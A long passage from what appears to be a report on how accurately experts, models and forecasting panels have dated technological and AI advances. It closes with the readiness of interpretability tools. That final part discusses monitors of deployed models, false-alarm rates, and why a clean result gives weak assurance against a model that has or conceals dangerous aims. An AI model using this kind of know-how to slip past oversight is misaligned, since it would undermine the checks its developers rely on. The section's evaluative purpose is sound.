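Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts overestimated the wait about as often as they underestimated it. If so, adding a few years to every forecast would not help. But this comparison leaves out events that never happened, since they have no date error, so forecasts as a whole may still be too early.

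Mullins, a member of the same team, repeated the exercise for the foundation Open Philanthropy in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). The study used 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and included only forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, some of them about population or the economy. The table covers the five methods with enough forecasts to compare and leaves out 12 forecasts that missed by more than 23 years.

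| Method | Forecasts | Happened on time (within 30%) | Happened at all | Average miss, if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Experts | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years |

Experts came last on "when", as before, but this time they also came last on "whether".

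This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one document, a 1964 RAND study by Gordon and Helmer that was among the first Delphi surveys, so the row mostly describes one panel. Half of the quantitative trend forecasts came from a United Nations projection of urban and rural populations, which are easier to forecast than a new weapon or vaccine. The success rates therefore partly reflect how hard the questions were. Fye and colleagues' comparison probably has the same problem, since forecasters choose a method to suit the subject. It is reasonable to think that experts are better at predicting whether a technology will arrive and that trend lines are better for predicting when, but there is little evidence for this.

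The events the RAND panel predicted that did happen came about six years sooner, on average, than the panel had expected. Some of its topics were worded so loosely that they seemed to describe things that already existed. For example, the panel expected armies to have a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

Mullins reports that every method beat a random guess, which would have succeeded 21% of the time, but the experts succeeded only 17% of the time. Mullins tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and wrongly took the absence of a significant result as evidence that the method was better. The 21% baseline assumes that events are spread evenly over 59 years. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, explains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) why he does not find that baseline convincing.

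### Experts and models on the same costs

A fairer test gives both methods the same question, as Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) did for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took cost forecasts that experts had given in formal interviews and surveys, known as elicitations, generated model forecasts from various past years, and compared both with actual costs in 2019.

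The models rest on two regularities. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

$$C(x) = C_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-b}$$

Wright's law gives a technology's cost as $C_0 (x/x_0)^{-b}$, where $x$ is the total amount produced so far, $C_0$ is the cost when that total was $x_0$, and $b$ sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of the total cuts the cost by a share $1 - 2^{-b}$, or about 20% when $b = 0.32$. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, regardless of production. *Forecasting technological innovation* (2012) tested both laws on past data and found that forecasts based on production did better than forecasts based on time. However, a forecaster who uses Wright's law to get a date must first predict future production.

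The models' forecasts were clearly more accurate than the experts'. Their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the real 2019 cost much more often, partly because the experts tended to give narrower ranges. The models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from the Italian climate research centre where one of the researchers works.

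Both methods were too pessimistic, with median forecasts for 2019 above the real costs for five of the six technologies. The researchers warn against generalising from so few technologies over ten years at most, especially since their costs are correlated. The models also had a small advantage over the experts, because researchers ran them after the fact on technologies that had survived long enough to leave a record of costs.

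Errors about cost can become much larger errors about dates. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, a 2022 paper by Way and colleagues, looked at projections from the large models that combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. Between 2010 and 2020 these assumed that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year, while the real fall was about 15%. Suppose that a technology becomes competitive once its cost has dropped by three-quarters. The wait is

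$$t = \frac{\ln 4}{-\ln(1-r)}$$

where $r$ is the yearly rate of decline. At 2.6% it is 53 years, and at 15% it is eight and a half. These models were not simple trend lines. Modellers had added minimum costs that they thought solar could never go below, and real prices repeatedly did.

A young technology may have little data to extrapolate from. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that equally defensible versions of the learning model gave very different forecasts even with the same learning rate. Someone has to choose between the versions, so the forecast still depends partly on expert judgement.

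Experts may be more useful for describing a technology than for predicting its price, which can be estimated from data. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. They then matched the answers to the learning rates of past technologies of the same type. The cost ranges this produced overlapped 83% to 100% with the actual costs of solar and wind technologies. The test was retrospective, though, and anyone rating the complexity of a solar panel today knows how cheap panels became, which could influence the rating.

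Experts may also help spot when a trend is about to break. *Crowd performance analysis*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, looked at 16 questions about measured trends that CSET's volunteer forecasters had answered. The early results suggested that the crowd could tell when a number would depart from its historical path, but 16 questions are too few to rely on.

### Computing against everything else

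In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*. It listed one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel to grade the list.

The eight judges rated each forecast on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true and 3 one that might still happen. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The standard is fairly strict, since a forecast that half the judges rated 2 and the other half rated 3 would fail.

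Accuracy differed widely between fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with below about 50% in every other field. The best-rated items included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright attributes the difference to the steady improvement and falling cost of computers, which anyone could already see in 1967. Kahn and Wiener relied on expert judgement, but they did best where they had a trend to follow.

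Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, accepted Albright's grades and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their forecasts. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates, which might only mean that they thought most items had a good chance. Muehlhauser argues that they were more confident than that, because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations with odds as high as five to one in favour (83%). The hundred "very likely" innovations should then have probabilities above 83%.

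If Kahn and Wiener gave each item a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50%. However, they wrote that their book did not try to predict particular aspects of the future. Nobody polled other experts in 1967, so the difficulty of the list is hard to judge. Muehlhauser thinks they were overconfident even on the milder reading, which seems right.

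Military forecasts show a similar divide between fields. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory, checked 81 statements from the 1990s about the year 2020. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

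Kott and Perconti's accuracy of 0.76 over more than twenty years is far higher than the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for horizons above ten years, but different scoring rules explain much of the gap. Kott and Perconti gave full credit if a technology had reached readiness level 8, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, in any technologically developed country by 2020. A system forecast in 1995 for 2020 that appeared in 2005 would therefore count as a full success, although it would fail the 30% rule because it appeared before mid-2012.

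Other choices also raised the score. Kott and Perconti left out vague statements, and some of the forecasts they kept were modest. One was that a mortar round would be precision guided, which Sweden's Strix round already was in the 1990s. Two sources contradicted each other about whether electromagnetic guns would be available on aircraft, so one of them was bound to be right. But Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible, if research succeeds" into a plain prediction, which would have lowered the score. Like the Japanese 70%, the 0.76 is weak evidence about timing.

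The gap between fields is more trustworthy than the average, because the judges applied the same rules to both groups. On the stricter of Kott and Perconti's two tests, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not determine why from their data.

### Why the errors point in different directions

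Energy costs fell faster than experts expected, while hibernation and error-free software did not arrive at all. One explanation is that a cost can fall in many ways, while a particular application usually depends on one route, as the Japanese forecasts for amorphous silicon cells did. The price of solar power falls if any manufacturer improves any part of any design, and lower prices increase sales, which lead to more improvement.

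The way errors are measured also contributes to the difference. Every technology on sale in 2019 had a cost that year, so a forecast of that cost can be too high or too low by a measurable amount. But if a technology never arrives, a forecast of its arrival date can only be too early.

Several results fit this explanation badly:

- The trend models were too pessimistic as well, so the error on costs can't just come from experts dwelling on obstacles. Meng and colleagues think that widespread policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. If so, six technologies that benefited from the same changes count for much less than six independent cases.
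- Costs do not always fall. The Comanche helicopter's doubled. Rapid falls are typical of things that factories make in large numbers, and Meng and colleagues' own models forecast lower costs in 2030 for more modular technologies than for less modular ones.
- Most of Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts were about applications, and these arrived by 2000. Steadily cheaper hardware supported all of them, so what mattered was probably whether an application depended on a broad trend or on a particular breakthrough.
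- Some applications without an obvious trend came early. Livestock cloning did, and so did the third of the RAND panel's forecasts that came true. That panel was too pessimistic about what happened and too optimistic about the rest.

Forecasters tend to underestimate progress when many competing producers can each advance it, and to overestimate the chance that one specific route will work. For a breakthrough that needs to succeed only once, their forecasts can be far too optimistic or far too pessimistic.

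### What went with better forecasts

The evidence most strongly supports forecasting from an existing trend. Albright's study found that forecasts were more accurate in computing, which had such trends, than in other fields, and Meng and colleagues found that models based on trends were more accurate than experts. In Mullins's data, forecasters who reasoned from a trend in words did almost as well as those who calculated one, although all the verbal forecasts came from a single NASA document. The trend has to be in something that controls the outcome. The steadily falling price of computing would have helped forecasters date business computers, but not verified software.

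Short-range forecasts also did better than long-range ones in Fye and colleagues' data, even though the scoring rule was stricter for them. A 30% window allows an error of seven and a half years either way on a 25-year forecast, but only about seven months on a two-year forecast. In Mullins's data, however, the success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that. Either most of the loss in accuracy happens within the first decade, or the widening window hides it.

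There is less evidence that precise statements come true more often. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation but succeeded about as often as others. In one NASA document that Mullins checked, 79% of the forecasts needed moderate interpretation, and 68% of them succeeded. The RAND panel's forecasts, however, were vague and mostly wrong.

Precise statements are at least easier to grade. Albright's judges agreed most about plain statements, such as the one on satellite broadcasts, and least about statements such as the one on new techniques for keeping fit. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which doesn't specify how often a weather forecast could be wrong and still count as reliable.

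## How well have experts dated advances in AI?

In the older studies, forecasts about computing came true more often than forecasts about other fields, largely because steady improvement in hardware gave forecasters a trend to follow. AI is part of computing, but experts have misdated some of its advances by decades, usually by expecting them too late. Their predictions of when people would use AI have a more mixed record, and several famous ones gave dates that were much too early.

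### The same date for a chatbot and a theory

Respondents to the 2019 Japanese Delphi survey expected technology that converses naturally with people to work by 2028 and to be available in Japan by 2030. They gave the same two years for a very different topic, a theory of why deep learning, the method behind today's AI, does well on cases outside its training data.

ChatGPT went online at the end of 2022. *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* (岸本 and 富澤, 2025) describes conversation with it as natural enough to feel like talking to a person. By that account, the technology arrived about six years earlier than forecast, and the product seven or eight years earlier. There is still no generally accepted theory, but the forecast date for one is two years away, so that forecast can't be scored yet.

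The survey put software that generates natural-seeming text, images and sound at 2027, with products by 2029. Public tools were producing convincing text and pictures by 2023, and convincing speech and music soon after, so this date was also several years too late. The error looks larger under the survey's own definition, which counts a technology as achieved once there are clear prospects for it in a laboratory. OpenAI published GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, six days before the first questionnaire opened in February 2019.

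The table sets these topics beside some others from NISTEP's results for the computing field. The last column is a rough grade.

| Topic | Technical date | Social date | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural conversation | 2028 | 2030 | In everyday use |
| Natural text, images and sound | 2027 | 2029 | In everyday use |
| Software that writes, debugs and tests programs | 2029 | 2032 | In everyday use, with people still checking |
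| Assistant that schedules meetings and drafts proposals | 2027 | 2030 | In use, with people still checking |
| Theory of deep learning | 2028 | 2030 | Not achieved |
| Unmanned farming with self-driving tractors | 2026 | 2027 | Tractors on sale, unmanned farms rare |
| Unmanned factories, shops, warehouses and deliveries | 2026 | 2029 | In some places only |

The technical dates in the table all fall within four years, but some of the technologies arrived several years early and others still show no sign of arriving. The survey was a poor guide even to the order of arrival. Respondents expected unmanned farms before natural-sounding text, but natural-sounding text came first. Part of the reason is that respondents gave most topics roughly the same wait, as in the 2014 survey. Of the 107 computing topics, 84 had technical dates from 2026 to 2030.

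岸本 and 富澤 searched the panels' topics in every round since 1987 for "AI" or "artificial intelligence". They found 13 in 1987 and 14 in 1992, falling to one in 2005 and none in the next round, about two years before neural networks transformed image recognition. The count then rose to 6, 29 and, in the latest survey, 44. 岸本 and 富澤 match the two peaks to the AI booms of the 1980s and the 2010s, and note that panels choose their topics a few years before publication. The panels seem to have written about AI mainly when it was already popular.

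The keyword search somewhat exaggerates the dip because it misses AI topics that don't use the term, such as the 2019 topics on conversation and on generated text and images. Still, the panels largely overlooked AI in those years, much as Gartner overlooked the smartphone in its charts.

### What AI researchers were asked

The largest surveys of AI researchers ask when something will be feasible and tell respondents to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey in a series that began in 2016. Its 2,778 respondents, surveyed in autumn 2023, had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get it done within a year. Each respondent answered for four of the 39 tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task.

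Respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each task. The researchers fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's answers, showing the probability that the task would be feasible by year $t$, and then averaged the curves:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The published date, the year when $\bar F(t)$ reaches 0.5, can hide wide disagreement. If half of a group were sure of the 2030s and the other half of the 2080s, the combined date would fall in between, in a year that nobody in the group expected.

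The best-known question is about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | 2061 |
| 2019 | People from the 2016 survey, asked again | 2076 |
| 2022 | Authors from the same two conferences | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors from six venues | 2047 |

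The 2016 group was 21% of the 1,634 authors contacted, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2019 row comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which puts the same people's earlier date at 2062. After three years of rapid progress, their combined date had moved to 2076. In 2019, a new group of researchers gave 2060 for a similar milestone.

The stability of the researchers' date before 2022 was not evidence of its accuracy. The date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, whereas the Japanese dates for cancer drugs kept receding. It then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues had also widened the sample from two venues to six, but found that this made no notable difference to opinion.

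The wording of the question changed the date more than the new evidence did. Half the respondents named the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability for fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. The 2047 result weights the two groups equally, so it is roughly a compromise between 2040 and 2057. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate.

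The researchers also asked some people when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. The answer was 2116, 69 years after the date for every *task*. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two milestones ought to arrive at about the same time. The researchers suggest several explanations, including that some respondents may have predicted adoption rather than capability, despite the instructions, and that thinking through particular jobs, such as surgeon, before the general question may have made full automation seem further away.

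*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, raises another concern, that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent those who are optimistic about what AI can do. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes a skew by age or region less likely, but it doesn't show what non-respondents believed. If optimists were over-represented, the field as a whole expected even slower progress than the survey shows, and the errors described below would be larger.

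The 2016 respondents expected 20 of their 32 milestones within ten years, so some are now due. They expected AI to write a high-school essay by 2026, and language models were doing so by the end of 2022. Their 2027 date for truck driving is harder to grade because driverless trucks run on some routes but human drivers still do nearly all the work. The 2023 respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would build a payment website from scratch, and the same for fine-tuning a language model on its own. Agents that finish a day's programming work can do the first and probably the second, so these dates were about right or slightly late. Grading a third milestone, a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a star such as Taylor Swift, would require a listening test.

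### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Of the forecasts that can be scored, researchers were furthest off on mathematics. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave AI a 50% chance within 27 years, or by about 2050, of solving long-standing open problems such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. That was the latest date for any of the 39 tasks. They put proofs of theorems publishable in a top mathematics journal at 22 years away.

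A year later, the expected date was later than before. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI solved its first, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and another of the seven problems. The 2023 forecast was therefore 24 years too late and the 2024 forecast 28 years too late, although researchers made them only three and two years before the event.

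If an event has a 50% chance of happening within 27 years, and the chance is the same every year, it will happen within the first three years about 7% of the time. One such surprise is therefore weak evidence against a group of forecasters. However, according to reports that Todd cites, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October 2026, so the forecast date for publishable theorems was also wrong by about two decades.

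A broader panel came closer. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has regularly surveyed experts since mid-2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered in August and September. Only 63 were computer scientists, and the rest were economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

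The 60% forecast was right in one sense, since the event happened before 2040. But spread evenly over the period, it implies only about a 6% chance in the first year, when the event happened. Todd, who sits on the panel and is more optimistic than most of its members, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

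Mathematics may be unusually favourable to rapid progress in AI. A proof needs no factory, licence or customer, and people can check it, often by computer. An AI system can also try thousands of approaches and needs only one to work, as with cloning livestock. These conditions explain why progress could be fast, but hardly anyone used them to predict it.

### Specialists against skilled generalists

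In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were subject specialists, and others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of forecasting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the forecasts for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known.

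Three of the AI questions were about how well language models would do on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025.

| What happened | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
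| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no event, the specialists' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The four results are closely related, so the misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

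Specialists did better than superforecasters on AI, but probably because they were more hopeful about their own field. In the same tournament, specialists also predicted faster progress in climate technology, which made them less accurate there. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, while the real price was $7.50. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

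Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of the whole group's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. This agrees with the studies of energy costs, in which models fitted to past data did better than experts.

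Superforecasters have since made bolder forecasts. The non-profit evaluator METR measures the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI model completes 80% of the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the newer panel's forecasts of this measure, collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The superforecasters' median forecast for when a model would reach eight hours was 2028, and the experts' was 2030.

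The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed before 2100, and gave 2050 as the likely year if that happened. AGI here meant a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of their labour. Nobody can score this forecast yet, but experts' recent record is a reason to doubt the 2050 date.

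The wording of panel questions can also mislead readers. One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities, but someone certain that progress will be moderate, who expects a fifth of the panel to choose rapid, would answer 20% for rapid while believing that the chance is zero. The institute later revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*.

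### Able to do the work, or doing it

The best-known AI forecasts that came too early were mostly about the use of AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small site that tracks prominent public predictions, had settled five of its 11 entries by September 2026 and marked only one as correct, the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal. Three of the four misses were about AI taking over work: that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth was that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

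In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none. Getting from a car that can handle an ordinary street to one that can run unattended takes a long time, because the car must also handle rare situations, and regulators and passengers must accept it. The Japanese forecasts for unmanned farms and deliveries allowed too little time for these steps, with only one to three years between a working technology and its availability in society.

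The use of AI, like its capabilities, has sometimes grown faster than forecasters expected. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the real figure was 5.7%, Todd reports. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But forecasters correctly expected that AI would have had no large effect on national output or employment by now.

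Forecast errors seem to depend on whether AI is used as a tool or works unattended. Forecasters have tended to underestimate the first kind of use and overestimate the second. A person can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, notice most of its mistakes and ignore the rest. An employer who replaces a radiologist or a driver with AI has to trust the system when nobody is checking. LEAP's experts expect AI to assist with 18% of work hours by 2030. If the past pattern holds, that forecast is more likely to be too low than too high.

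Company leaders' dates were too early, but often not by much. Todd estimates that events they expected within six months took six to 18 months. The claim about code fits this estimate, since AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies by late 2026, but the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's claim about radiologists does not.

### Are only the successes noticed?

The best test of this picture is a list of questions fixed before the outcomes were known. Anecdotes could bias it toward the milestones AI has reached, because a mathematical proof gets more news coverage than a robot that still can't fold laundry.

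The 2022 tournament fixed its list of questions in advance, and its scorers reported both the climate technologies that arrived later than forecast and the AI advances that arrived earlier. The LEAP questions were also fixed in advance. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, AI scored far higher than forecast. Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was also well above the average, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

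Todd attributes part of the error to people expecting steady gains. When a score rises from 2% to 4%, it is easy to expect 6% next, but progress has been closer to doubling. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 32% after two years, while one that gains two points every six months reaches 10%. In early 2025 it was also unclear whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last, and Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

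Other fixed lists show errors in both directions. An AI Digest survey asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analysed the results. Three AI Futures Project staff, who placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 participants, reviewed their errors in the organisation's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. AI did better than the group expected at Cybench, a hacking test, while public attention to AI grew more slowly than expected. The three did worst on tests of fixing software bugs and of AI research engineering, where progress was slower than they had predicted. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events are moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario the organisation also wrote.

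The researchers' surveys also provide a partial test. Grace and colleagues kept all 32 milestones from 2016 in the later rounds, including any that AI might already have reached. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 21 milestones moved earlier and the dates for 11 moved later. The average shift was one year, much smaller than the 13-year shift for high-level machine intelligence, so progress did not look equally surprising in every area.

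Fixed lists are biased towards abilities that AI is about to acquire, because people write benchmarks for those abilities and can score them easily. Questions about test results therefore outnumber questions about physical work such as plumbing. Some questions also go unscored. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019, and only 69 had a clear answer by June 2023 (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). The objection therefore has some force for AI in general, but little for mathematics and programming, where pre-registered forecasts fell far short of actual progress. A fuller test would grade all 39 tasks from the 2023 survey when they come due, including folding laundry and wiring a new house, which respondents expected in about 2040.

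## When were interpretability tools expected to be ready, and where do they stand?

AI models have often gained capabilities earlier than forecast. There are far fewer forecasts of when people will be able to see how the models work, and most of the dated ones come from organisations that were building or funding interpretability tools. These forecasts also differ in wording, and a tool that "explains" a decision to a customer, one that "detects" a flaw and one that lets a scientist "understand" a model are different products.

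Interpretability tools work from activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Explainable AI is an older, broader label for any method that gives people reasons for a system's output, including methods that never look inside the system.

### What each use demands

The least demanding use of interpretability tools is to suggest ideas to a scientist studying a model. A tool is ready for this use when its suggestions are right often enough to save time. The scientist checks each suggestion by other means, so a wrong one might waste an afternoon.

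A company can also use the tool's results as supporting evidence, alongside behavioral tests, when it decides whether to release a model. It needs to know how often the tool finds a real problem and how often it reports one that isn't there, measured on a model like the one it is considering releasing rather than on a smaller one from two years ago.

A monitor in production reads a model's activity while customers use it and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Dangerous behaviour is rare in live use, so false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose a model handles a million sessions a day and tries something harmful in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about 10,100 alarms a day, of which 90 are real. If it wrongly flags only one harmless session in 10,000, it raises about 190, and a team can review them all. A monitor that misses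 many harmful sessions can still be worth running as a backup to other checks, but not as the main safeguard.

The most demanding use is assurance that a model has no dangerous aims, because people would then be relying on the tool finding nothing. Let $p$ be the chance, before anyone looks, that the model has such aims, and $s$ the chance that the tool would detect them. If the tool never raises a false alarm, the chance that remains after a clean result is

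$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

If a model has a 10% chance of having dangerous aims, a clean result lowers that chance to 5.3% if the tool detects half of all dangerous aims, to 2.2% if it detects 80%, and to about 0.1% if it detects 99%. The detection rate $s$ is hard to measure. Researchers can train models to have dangerous aims and count how many the tool finds, but to be 95% confident that it detects at least 99%, they would need to test about 300 such models without a miss. Even then, planted aims may be easier to find than aims that arise by accident or that a model conceals.

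*Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who is optimistic about using these tools to demonstrate misalignment, meaning aims that the developers did not intend. But Nanda adds that "failure to do so tells us little". Nobody knows $s$ well enough to put a number on the formula's left-hand side.

### Explanations by 2021

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran an early large interpretability programme with a fixed end date. It drew up the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the software toolkit that came out of it. According to DARPA's 2018 web page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the programme aimed to produce more explainable models without losing much accuracy, and to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA wrote that new systems would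 be able to explain their rationale and convey how they would behave in the future. The final deliverable was much more modest, a library of software modules that other developers could refine and turn into military or commercial products.

The placement was accurate for the library, since a public toolkit of code, papers and reports existed when the programme ended. It is less clear that the programme achieved its larger aims. Eleven teams developed the techniques, and user studies with about 12,700 people showed that no single kind of explanation suited every user. A planned computational model of how people understand explanations proved too ambitious. The organisers had also meant to test the teams on common problems, but let them work on a variety of problems instead, which made the techniques harder to compare.

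A grader using the Japanese scale would probably choose "partly realised". The result also fits the pattern GAO described in 1999, in which Pentagon research funding usually ended at level 5.

The technology being explained then changed, and a readiness level reached on one kind of model does not carry over to the next. Many of the programme's methods, such as heat maps showing which part of a picture had influenced the result, suited image classifiers. ChatGPT appeared the year after the programme ended, and a heat map does little to show whether a chatbot is being honest.

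Gartner's emerging technologies charts for 2019 and 2020 both listed explainable AI. The label covers commercial products that, for example, show a bank which factors led its software to refuse a loan. If those products reach the plateau, that will be good evidence about the market for explaining decisions but very weak evidence that anyone can detect a dangerous aim in an AI system.

### Reasons, or true reasons

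Japan's latest Delphi survey includes a topic on AI that can explain its judgement and the grounds for it. The survey has 836 topics, had two rounds of questioning in 2024 and looks ahead to 2055, according to NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024). The topic has an importance score of 76 in the list that 岸本 and 富澤 compiled. At least 33 of the survey's 44 AI topics scored higher, including one on stopping the spread of disinformation, which scored 85.

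The topic will be hard to grade. Any chatbot will already explain its judgement if asked, and the explanation will usually sound sensible, but it may not match the computation that produced the answer. A lenient grader could mark the topic as realised today, while one who required the explanation to match the computation would say it is still at the research stage.

In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. They defined this as the system correctly explaining its internal process in a way people can understand. About a fifth of respondents thought this more likely than not.

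The same researchers were far too pessimistic about mathematics, so they may be too pessimistic about interpretability. But unlike proofs, explanations of AI systems have to be right routinely, even as the systems change, and there are no known answers to check them against. In that respect, interpretability is closer to writing large programmes without errors, which Japanese experts expected far too early.

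### Anthropic's 2027 goal

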